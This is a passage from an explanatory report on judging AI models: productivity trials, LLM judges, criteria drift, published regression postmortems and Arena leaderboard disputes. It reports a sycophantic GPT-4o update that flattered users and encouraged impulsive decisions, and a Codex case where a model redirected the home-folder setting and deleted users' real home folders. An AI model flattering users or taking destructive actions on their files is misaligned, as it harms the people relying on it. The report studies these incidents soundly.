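As a measure of speed, the 19% is history. The tools are nearly two years old, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well help with smaller projects or unfamiliar code. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) explained why it didn't trust the results:

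- More programmers refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected to benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of these.
- Some ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

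The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But the missing people and tasks were those for which AI seemed most helpful, so the real time saving was probably larger than measured. METR thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

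Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected value to rise less than speed, because people also use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't really need.

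There are good reasons to discount these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. The median respondent also believed that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was recording a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so both could be right, but the trial shows that such estimates can easily be wrong.

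### The same answers judged for different users

Itzhak and colleagues, whose survey of vibe-testing appeared earlier, also automated the practice to measure how much the verdict depends on the user. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that person would ask and what they value in an answer.
2. A language model rewrites a benchmark problem as that user might phrase it.
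3. Two competing models answer, and the benchmark's tests check whether their code works.
4. If only one answer is correct, it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity, tone and fit with the user's workflow, and the system weights these by their importance to that user. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped.

The researchers wrote four personas and drew 100 short Python problems from each of two benchmarks. As a control, they also paraphrased the problems neutrally, for example by adding "Perform the following task:". If any change of wording could alter the result, the control would alter it too. On the first benchmark, GPT-5.1 won this share of comparisons against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open-weight model:

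| Persona | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 lost almost every comparison with GPT-OSS-20B on the original prompts but clearly won on the personalised ones. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 usually gives short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. GPT-5.1 therefore looks unhelpful to a beginner when the prompt doesn't mention the reader, but it can give a suitable explanation when asked for one. Adding only one to three words to the prompt, such as asking for "a simple function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 0.03 to 0.16.

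The difference is even larger in the column for the original prompts, where GPT-5.1 wins 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the developer. These prompts are the same for every persona, so the difference must come from the judging standards.

Human judgements support the results for the original prompts much better than those for the personalised ones. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers on behalf of the beginner or the developer. On 24 comparisons with original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89%. These figures are inflated because the researchers had chosen shorter answers on which at least two LLM judges agreed. The students also judged different pairs of models, although one of these pairs, GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, showed the same pattern, with GPT-5.1 winning 9% of the time for the beginner and 88% for the developer.

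On eight comparisons with personalised prompts, the students agreed with one another only 40% of the time and with the LLM judges 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. They said the task was exhausting, and several admitted to skimming the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the check inconclusive, so the only evidence for the rise from 0.03 to 0.77 is the LLM judges' verdicts. The rise may partly reflect those judges' preferences. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also the models being compared.

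Personalising the prompts didn't always matter. For the beginner, Qwen3-32B beat the smaller Qwen3-14B 54% of the time either way. Most of the personas were invented, although a profile based on a real beginner's Reddit posts gave a similar result, with GPT-5.1 rising from 0.04 to 0.68 on 25 problems. The experiment didn't measure whether an actual beginner would learn more from the winning model.

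### Standards that change during grading

Each persona had fixed preferences, but real users often discover theirs while reading the answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

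Nine practitioners tried it on 100 outputs from GPT-3.5, which had to name up to three well-known people or things in a tweet and leave out hashtags. Five of them thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what the criteria are.

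Some of this drift comes from learning. A teacher who has read 30 essays understands the common mistakes better than when she wrote the marking scheme, and may rightly go back and change some marks. But drift can decide the result when a user compares two models. If the user grades all of model A's answers and then relaxes a rule before grading model B's, the grades will favour B for no good reason. Trying to be consistent can also distort the grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only because they had marked earlier ones that way.

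Drift comes from how people grade rather than from the model, so it should still occur even though EvalGen is an older tool and GPT-3.5 is obsolete. The evidence for it is limited, however, because the study had nine volunteers and no comparison group, participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and most worked on a task they hadn't chosen. Their criteria might have settled with more time or on a task they knew well, although Shankar and colleagues doubt it because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them.

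In a later study, *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 people who used LLM judges at work as they corrected a model's scores for items such as CVs, essays and descriptions of patients. The participants again found their criteria gradually by looking at the scores, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Several members of the team had also worked on the EvalGen study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Their new tool, Attune, compares items in pairs, derives scores and rules from the comparisons, and lets the user correct them, so users don't have to supply criteria at the start. Eight specialists who tried Attune quickly came to trust its criteria, but a user who accepts a plausible list too readily may never notice what it leaves out.

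Graders don't always apply the criteria they have. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people scored models' answers on several separate qualities over more than one round. They tended to merge the qualities into a few general impressions, and they liked longer answers with more references even when the quality was doubtful. Their judgements also drifted between rounds.

LLM judges, like people, can ignore the criteria they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the criterion for each answer, so that whatever had passed should now fail. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been badly worded, though the researchers checked a selection by hand. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response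 Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make a judge's scores more stable when the wording of the prompt changed. Stable scores can still be wrong, so a user who relies on an LLM judge could reverse a few of her own criteria and check whether the verdicts change.

### What blinding, timing and written criteria can fix

In a blind comparison, the user can't favour a model for its name, price or reviews. Hiding the names works less well over a long session than for single answers, and a regular user may recognise GPT-5.1 from its terse replies. She can check whether she recognises the models by guessing which one wrote each answer after she has graded it. If she is right at least 15 times out of 20, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time, the comparison wasn't really blind.

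Blinding doesn't stop a user from being swayed by an answer's appearance, since a long answer with many references looks just as impressive without a model's name on it. She can reduce this effect by checking facts and running code before she forms an overall opinion. Blinding also doesn't stop her from choosing prompts that suit one of the models, and it doesn't make her preferences match anyone else's.

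A user can correct a false memory of speed by writing down how long each task takes instead of relying on an overall impression. To find out whether AI saves time, she also needs to do some tasks without it for comparison. She should list the tasks first, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and then do all of them, including any she regrets having to do by hand. If she tosses the coin only for tasks she wouldn't mind doing without AI, she will repeat the problem that spoiled METR's second trial.

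Even a careful timing test needs many tasks. METR's first trial had 246, and its confidence interval still ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. If one programmer's tasks varied as much, 20 of them would give an interval about three and a half times as wide on a logarithmic scale. If she measured no effect, the true effect could still be anywhere from 42% less time to 72% more. She would notice if AI cut her time by two thirds but not if it cut it by a fifth. Timing also doesn't show whether the results are equally good. Some participants in METR's second trial said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI.

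Written criteria help a user notice when her standards change and correct for it. Lampa advises writing them before seeing any answers, which stops the user from adjusting them to suit a favourite model, but the EvalGen study suggests that her first list will be incomplete. She can fill gaps before the real test by trying the criteria on a few practice tasks. She should read both models' answers to these with the names removed, because criteria drawn from one model's output will mostly cover that model's faults. Then she can finalise the list and grade the real test, with the two models' answers in mixed order. If an answer still exposes a gap in the criteria, she should add the missing rule and regrade every answer from both models.

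## Case reports of faults found by users, and of false alarms

Users often complain that a model they rely on has got worse. Engineers use the term "quality regression" for a drop in the quality of a model or product after a change to it. A complaint alone doesn't establish one, because the user may have had a run of bad luck, moved on to harder work or come to expect more. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so a vague sense of decline is weak evidence. But AI companies have confirmed several such complaints after their own tests had found nothing wrong, and have published accounts of what the tests missed.

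### A GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

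OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company's fixed tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also chatted with the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that it felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update.

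Ordinary users' ratings were misleading twice, first in training and then in testing. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT to the model's training signals. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI then evaluated the resulting model with an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of clicks.

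A personal evaluation has the same weakness if the user just picks the answer they like best. Flattery is pleasant in a single reply, but it does harm later, when someone acts on bad advice. A user can check for flattery by describing a plan they know to be poor, or by presenting the same argument once as their own and once as a rival's.

The expert testers judged this update better than the figures did, but their success is hard to generalise from. Unlike most users, they knew OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour in detail. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. It now says it will block a launch over testers' impressions even when the A/B test looks good. If the testers are often wrong, this policy will delay some good updates.

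### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse and less consistent answers. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 August that Anthropic had confirmed a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4.1, caused by an update to the software that runs the model. He thought this was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that Anthropic had identified by mid-September.

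The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third bug, a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips), sometimes removed the most probable option when the model was choosing its next word.

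These details come from a summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which also explains why the company took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Arithmetic also helps explain this. Suppose a test sends the model one request per question, and the model normally passes 80%. If 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score falls by less than one point. Even at the 16% peak, it would fall by at most 13 points, and only if the evaluation ran during that hour.

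The bug affected some users more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message during this time. On Google's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000. Two people using the same model could therefore honestly disagree about whether it had got worse. The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

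Anthropic also limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this protects privacy but keeps engineers from seeing the examples they need to reproduce a bug. A user who submits a bad conversation therefore gives the company evidence it might not otherwise be able to see. Online posts without examples were less useful. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but McAllister writes that the company had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes to its systems, and the change had seemed routine.

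In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. It promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the servers that customers use. Some engineers thought that wasn't enough. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug printed its results without automatically checking whether they were right.

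### Complaints about Codex

Around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, more and more users said that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was getting worse. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, shows how hard such complaints are to interpret. Some people say that Codex has become almost unusable even for the smallest tasks. Others report that it hangs, which could be due to an outage and isn't evidence of the quality of its code. Several mainly say that they agree.

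*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time, although its usage and main product figures showed no immediate sign of a problem. All employees switched to the setup that customers had. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware it had run on, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also reran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the program since 0.40.

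The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises long conversations to make room for new text, and evaluations confirmed that its work got worse each time it did this within a session. A growing share of sessions included such summaries. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which OpenAI advises against for the best performance.

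The last two findings make it harder to tell a real decline from a false alarm. A user whose conversations have grown longer gets worse results even if OpenAI hasn't changed anything. Rerunning a short test from the summer wouldn't show this decline, because the test would still be short.

The investigation also missed a regression in version 0.43, released on 1 October, which johnzfitch attributes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure that ran whenever the program started. He reported it in January 2026 with the cause, benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed in version 0.80. OpenAI's evaluations had covered version 0.43 without revealing the fault. But this bug can't explain the first complaints, which started about two weeks before that version came out. Most of the public anger about Codex still has no established cause, though OpenAI's result doesn't rule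 one out.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew in March and April 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed one of the best known on GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports. Anthropic at first pointed to known settings. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged changing how much Claude Code reasons by default but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. A week later it published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blames three changes:

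| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent, and most never changed the setting back |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug deleted it again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
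| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Fewer words from the talkative Opus 4.7 | The quality of the code fell |

All three faults were in the harness. The models and the API hadn't changed, so a benchmark run through the API would not have revealed the faults.

The three changes escaped notice in different ways. Anthropic had tested medium effort and knew that it scored slightly lower, but wrongly judged that users would prefer the shorter waits. The deletion bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Once investigators started looking for it, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

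Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less for several weeks without seeing a drop in its evaluations. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

No individual could have measured a drop of that size with a personal suite. If 3% means three percentage points, and the instruction changes the result on a fifth of tasks, detecting the drop with 80% probability takes about 1,700 tasks. The instruction was also in place for only four days, so it can't have caused the complaints of March and early April. Users noticed that something was wrong with Claude Code, but they didn't discover this fault.

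Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were based on real problems. Anthropic thanked the people who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples, and said they had allowed it to find and fix the faults. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions. Some customers weren't satisfied. Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by the earlier responses, and one who doubted that every problem had been fixed.

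### What one user's logs could show

The detailed evidence for the GitHub complaint, issue 42796, came from records that Claude Code keeps on the user's own computer. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (single actions such as opening or changing a file) between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs. It divides the time into periods:

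| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per file edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer who changes a file without reading it is likely to break something, so these are sensible warning signs. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, so Claude Code was behaving differently in this user's projects in March than in early February.

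The analysis also links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic introduced this change gradually between 5 and 12 March, and the first complaints about quality that the analysis cites date from 8 March. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, disputed the link in a reply posted as bcherny. He said the new setting changed only what appeared on the screen, not how much the model reasoned. He added that reasoning would now be missing from the saved logs, which might have misled Claude when it analysed them.

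The user's own figures support Cherny on the main point. The analysis estimates that a typical piece of reasoning was about 2,200 characters long in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all of it was hidden. Nearly the whole fall came before the hiding began. But Cherny's remark about missing text doesn't explain the fall, because the estimates rely on the length of a code attached to each piece of reasoning. The code was still in the logs after the text disappeared, and its length had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the visible reasoning.

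Cherny named two changes that would have affected the amount of reasoning. On 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 began setting its own reasoning length. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a change it later reversed. The February change fits the logs better, because reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week. Anthropic's later account doesn't list the February change as a fault, and the three changes it does list all came after reads per edit had fallen.

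The user had also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system. In March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, and Claude Code's requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The number of prompts he typed hardly changed, so each one set off far more unsupervised work. According to the analysis, part of the increase was deliberate, but much of the rest was wasted effort by a weaker model. The logs can't be used to separate the two, because both happened in the same weeks. Some of the new projects may also have had less existing code to read.

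The early baseline also rests on little data. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the third. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so nobody could check what was normal before then. The weekly figures start at 21.8 reads per edit and drop to 6.3 a week later, within what the analysis calls the good period. Since the ratio fell by more than two thirds while the user was satisfied, it depends on more than the quality of the model.

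Another claim in the analysis is weaker. The user wrote a script to catch Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility, and it was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he had added each phrase it searched for after seeing Claude use it, and the analysis doesn't state whether the script was running before March. If it wasn't, the earlier count of zero is not evidence that Claude's behavior changed.

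The analysis also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Its evidence is that the typical amount of reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after the reasoning was hidden, up from 2.6-fold before. The 8.8-fold figure depends on one hour with only 13 pieces of reasoning. Without that hour and another with only 50, the variation is 2.6-fold, the same as before.

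Shortly after his first reply, Cherny examined five conversations that another user had submitted. Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number, even though the user had set the effort to high. Cherny suggested turning off the February feature as a workaround, but the user tried this and reported similarly poor results. The conversations therefore gave some support to the complaint that Claude sometimes reasoned too little, although hiding the reasoning wasn't the cause. Anthropic could compare these five conversations with its own records, which made them more useful for finding a cause than thousands of log files it couldn't check in this way.

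Asking the model doesn't settle such questions. Axios reports that when the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the dispute, it replied that the changes were real but the most extreme accusations were overstated. This was a reasonable summary of what people were writing online, but Claude can't inspect Anthropic's servers. In a note at the end of the log analysis, Claude writes that it can't tell from the inside whether it is reasoning deeply.

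### Trackers that repeat the same test every day

An independent tracker can avoid some of these problems by keeping the tasks the same. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on a selection from SWE-Bench Pro and looks for statistically significant drops. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. MarginLab uses the newest public version of Claude Code, so its results also reflect faults in the harness. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro matter less here than on a leaderboard, because a task that always fails makes the tracker less sensitive but can't create a false decline.

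In late January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. A member of the Claude Code team replied that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that Anthropic had removed it on the 28th. This is the closest case to a confirmed detection, but the fault was too brief to explain the whole drop. To lower the 30-day average by four points, a two-day fault would have had to lower the score by 60 points on each day. Something else, possibly chance, must have contributed.

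The tracker used about 50 tasks a day. At a pass rate of around 55%, chance can move one day's score by 14 points in either direction. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day, which would multiply the number of runs by at least 30. MarginLab's developers estimated that their small version would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, though they used a cheaper subscription. Combining a week of results reduces the effect of chance, but a two-day fault can end before the weekly figure shows it.

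Brown reports a larger drop in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. Claude Code passed about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell over a week to about 52%. Three versions of Codex stayed between 54% and 58%. Brown calls the fall real because it passed the usual significance threshold, p < 0.05. But he had daily results for 95 days, and at that threshold about five of them would look significant even if nothing had changed. The 52% is also a single day's score, and Brown warns readers not to trust a single bad day. He sells a service for switching between models, so he benefits if people worry about declines. The drop may be real, but he identifies no cause.

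Even a much larger tracker would have missed some of the confirmed faults. Claude's deletion bug appeared only after a user had left a session idle for an hour, and an automated test normally works through its tasks without a break. Tests can also miss faults that appear only in long conversations or with unusual combinations of tools. The main advantage of user reports is that millions of users try far more situations than any fixed test covers.

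### How often the complaints are wrong

Nobody knows what share of complaints about declining quality are false alarms. We can't estimate it from the confirmed cases, because a company is more likely to publish a detailed account when it has found and fixed something. If a company confirms five of the 20 waves of complaints in a year and never mentions the other 15, a reader of its published reports will see only cases in which users were right. OpenAI's Codex report is valuable because it is one of the few detailed accounts of a search that found no major fault.

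Not all unconfirmed complaints are false alarms. Outsiders can seldom prove what a company's servers did, and the company may have missed the fault, as OpenAI did with version 0.43 of Codex. Some explanations also remain unproven. At the end of 2023, for example, people who found ChatGPT lazy suggested that it was doing less because the date was in December and it had associated winter with less work.

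Many users suspect that companies secretly switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy. Anthropic states that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". None of the confirmed cases contradicts this, though the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The promise also doesn't cover every change that can lower quality. Anthropic didn't break it by lowering the default effort to shorten waits, but many customers got worse answers.

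Any popular product always draws some complaints, because thousands of its users get bad results by chance, and those with striking experiences are the most likely to post. Anthropic said that the reports of early March 2026 were at first hard to distinguish from this normal variation. A sudden rise in complaints is more informative than a large number. Reports that share an unusual symptom, such as Thai characters in English text, are also more informative, because hundreds of people wouldn't see the same one by chance.

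A few reports are enough when a fault is severe and specific. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without the usual protections. The model tried to change the setting that stores the location of the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Anyone can check whether a folder is missing, so the investigators didn't have to ask whether users' expectations had risen.

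### Checking a suspected decline

A user who suspects a regression can learn more from a few saved tasks than from a forum, provided she has results from before the trouble started. If she chooses the baseline afterwards, she will tend to remember a stretch when everything went unusually well, and an ordinary week will look like a decline. It's better to run the same tasks every week or two while nothing seems wrong, and to record the program version, effort setting and date.

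She can then vary one thing at a time. In April 2026, a user's saved prompts would have produced the usual quality through the API but worse results in Claude Code, which would have suggested a fault in the harness. Answers can differ between the two even when nothing is wrong, so she needs earlier results from both. Raising the effort setting would have exposed the changed default, and starting a new session would have avoided the deletion bug. If all her saved tasks come out as well as before, her recent work may have been harder or her conversations longer.

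If the decline persists, she can submit one of the bad conversations through the product's feedback command and include the result the same prompt used to give. Engineers can then read a conversation that privacy rules might otherwise keep from them, and they may be able to trace the decline to a particular server or setting.

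## Pooled votes and shared tests as evidence of capability

One person's 20 tasks seldom show which of two leading models is better, but combined results from thousands of people might. Users can pool their judgements by voting on answers to their own prompts, or pool their tests by recording tasks and results in a form that others can reuse and combine. Voting takes seconds, so far more people do it. Arena, the best-known voting site, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company.

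### From a vote to a score

Arena collects pairwise votes, in which a user chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt. It works like this:

1. The user types any prompt.
2. The site picks two models, and both answer side by side without their names.
3. The user votes for one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad.
4. The site reveals the names. If the user continues the conversation, the site picks two new models and shows both of them the winning answer.
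5. A statistical model turns everybody's votes into one score for each AI model.

Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from swaying the vote. Nobody supplies a correct answer, so the vote records only which answer the user preferred.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also common in sport. It gives each model a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

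P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

The software calculates the model strengths that make the actual votes most likely. A tie counts as one win and one loss, and a clear vote counts as two wins for the same side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 2.33 to 1 for B over C. In the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time, even without any direct votes between them. If A then wins only 60 of 100 votes against C, no set of strengths fits all three results. The best fit predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 63% and A beats C 67%. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single scale from strong to weak explains the votes, and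 when it doesn't, the scores alone don't show the mismatch.

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used to rate chess players, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%.

### Private testing before a release

In April 2025, Arena users asked about the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard, which differed from the version Meta had released for download. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard model was customised to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025).

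In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then showed how much private testing developers did on Arena. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses.

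Choosing the best of many variants raises a score because some variants are better at pleasing Arena's users and some are lucky with their votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. In its own simulation of identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

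A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the role of luck. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about six points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would then, on average, score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires for a listing, the highest-scoring of 27 would be about 22 points too high. New votes after the release remove this error.

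Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena pointed out that this difference is unsurprising, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But four other models ranked between the copies, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

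Real differences between variants don't shrink with more votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, argues that they aren't a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most capable, but if it wins because its answers are longer or more cheerful, the developer has chosen the wrong one. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address unpublished scores, which also hide how well developers are doing at building useful models.

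Testing on Arena gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. To test how much such data helps, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters. That's true, but the model improved on Arena-like prompts and hardly anywhere else, which is still a reason not to treat an Arena score as a measure of general capability.

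Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of the data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The paper's lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding its estimate for models with downloadable weights brings the total to about 39%.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Here they are beside the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy:

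| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives a private variant's results |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show users the models whose scores are most uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
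| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also marked some scores as "preliminary" since September 2025. If a developer tested a model privately before release, its score keeps the mark until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but the mark doesn't show how many variants the developer tried. A developer that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

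### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take too long, so their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

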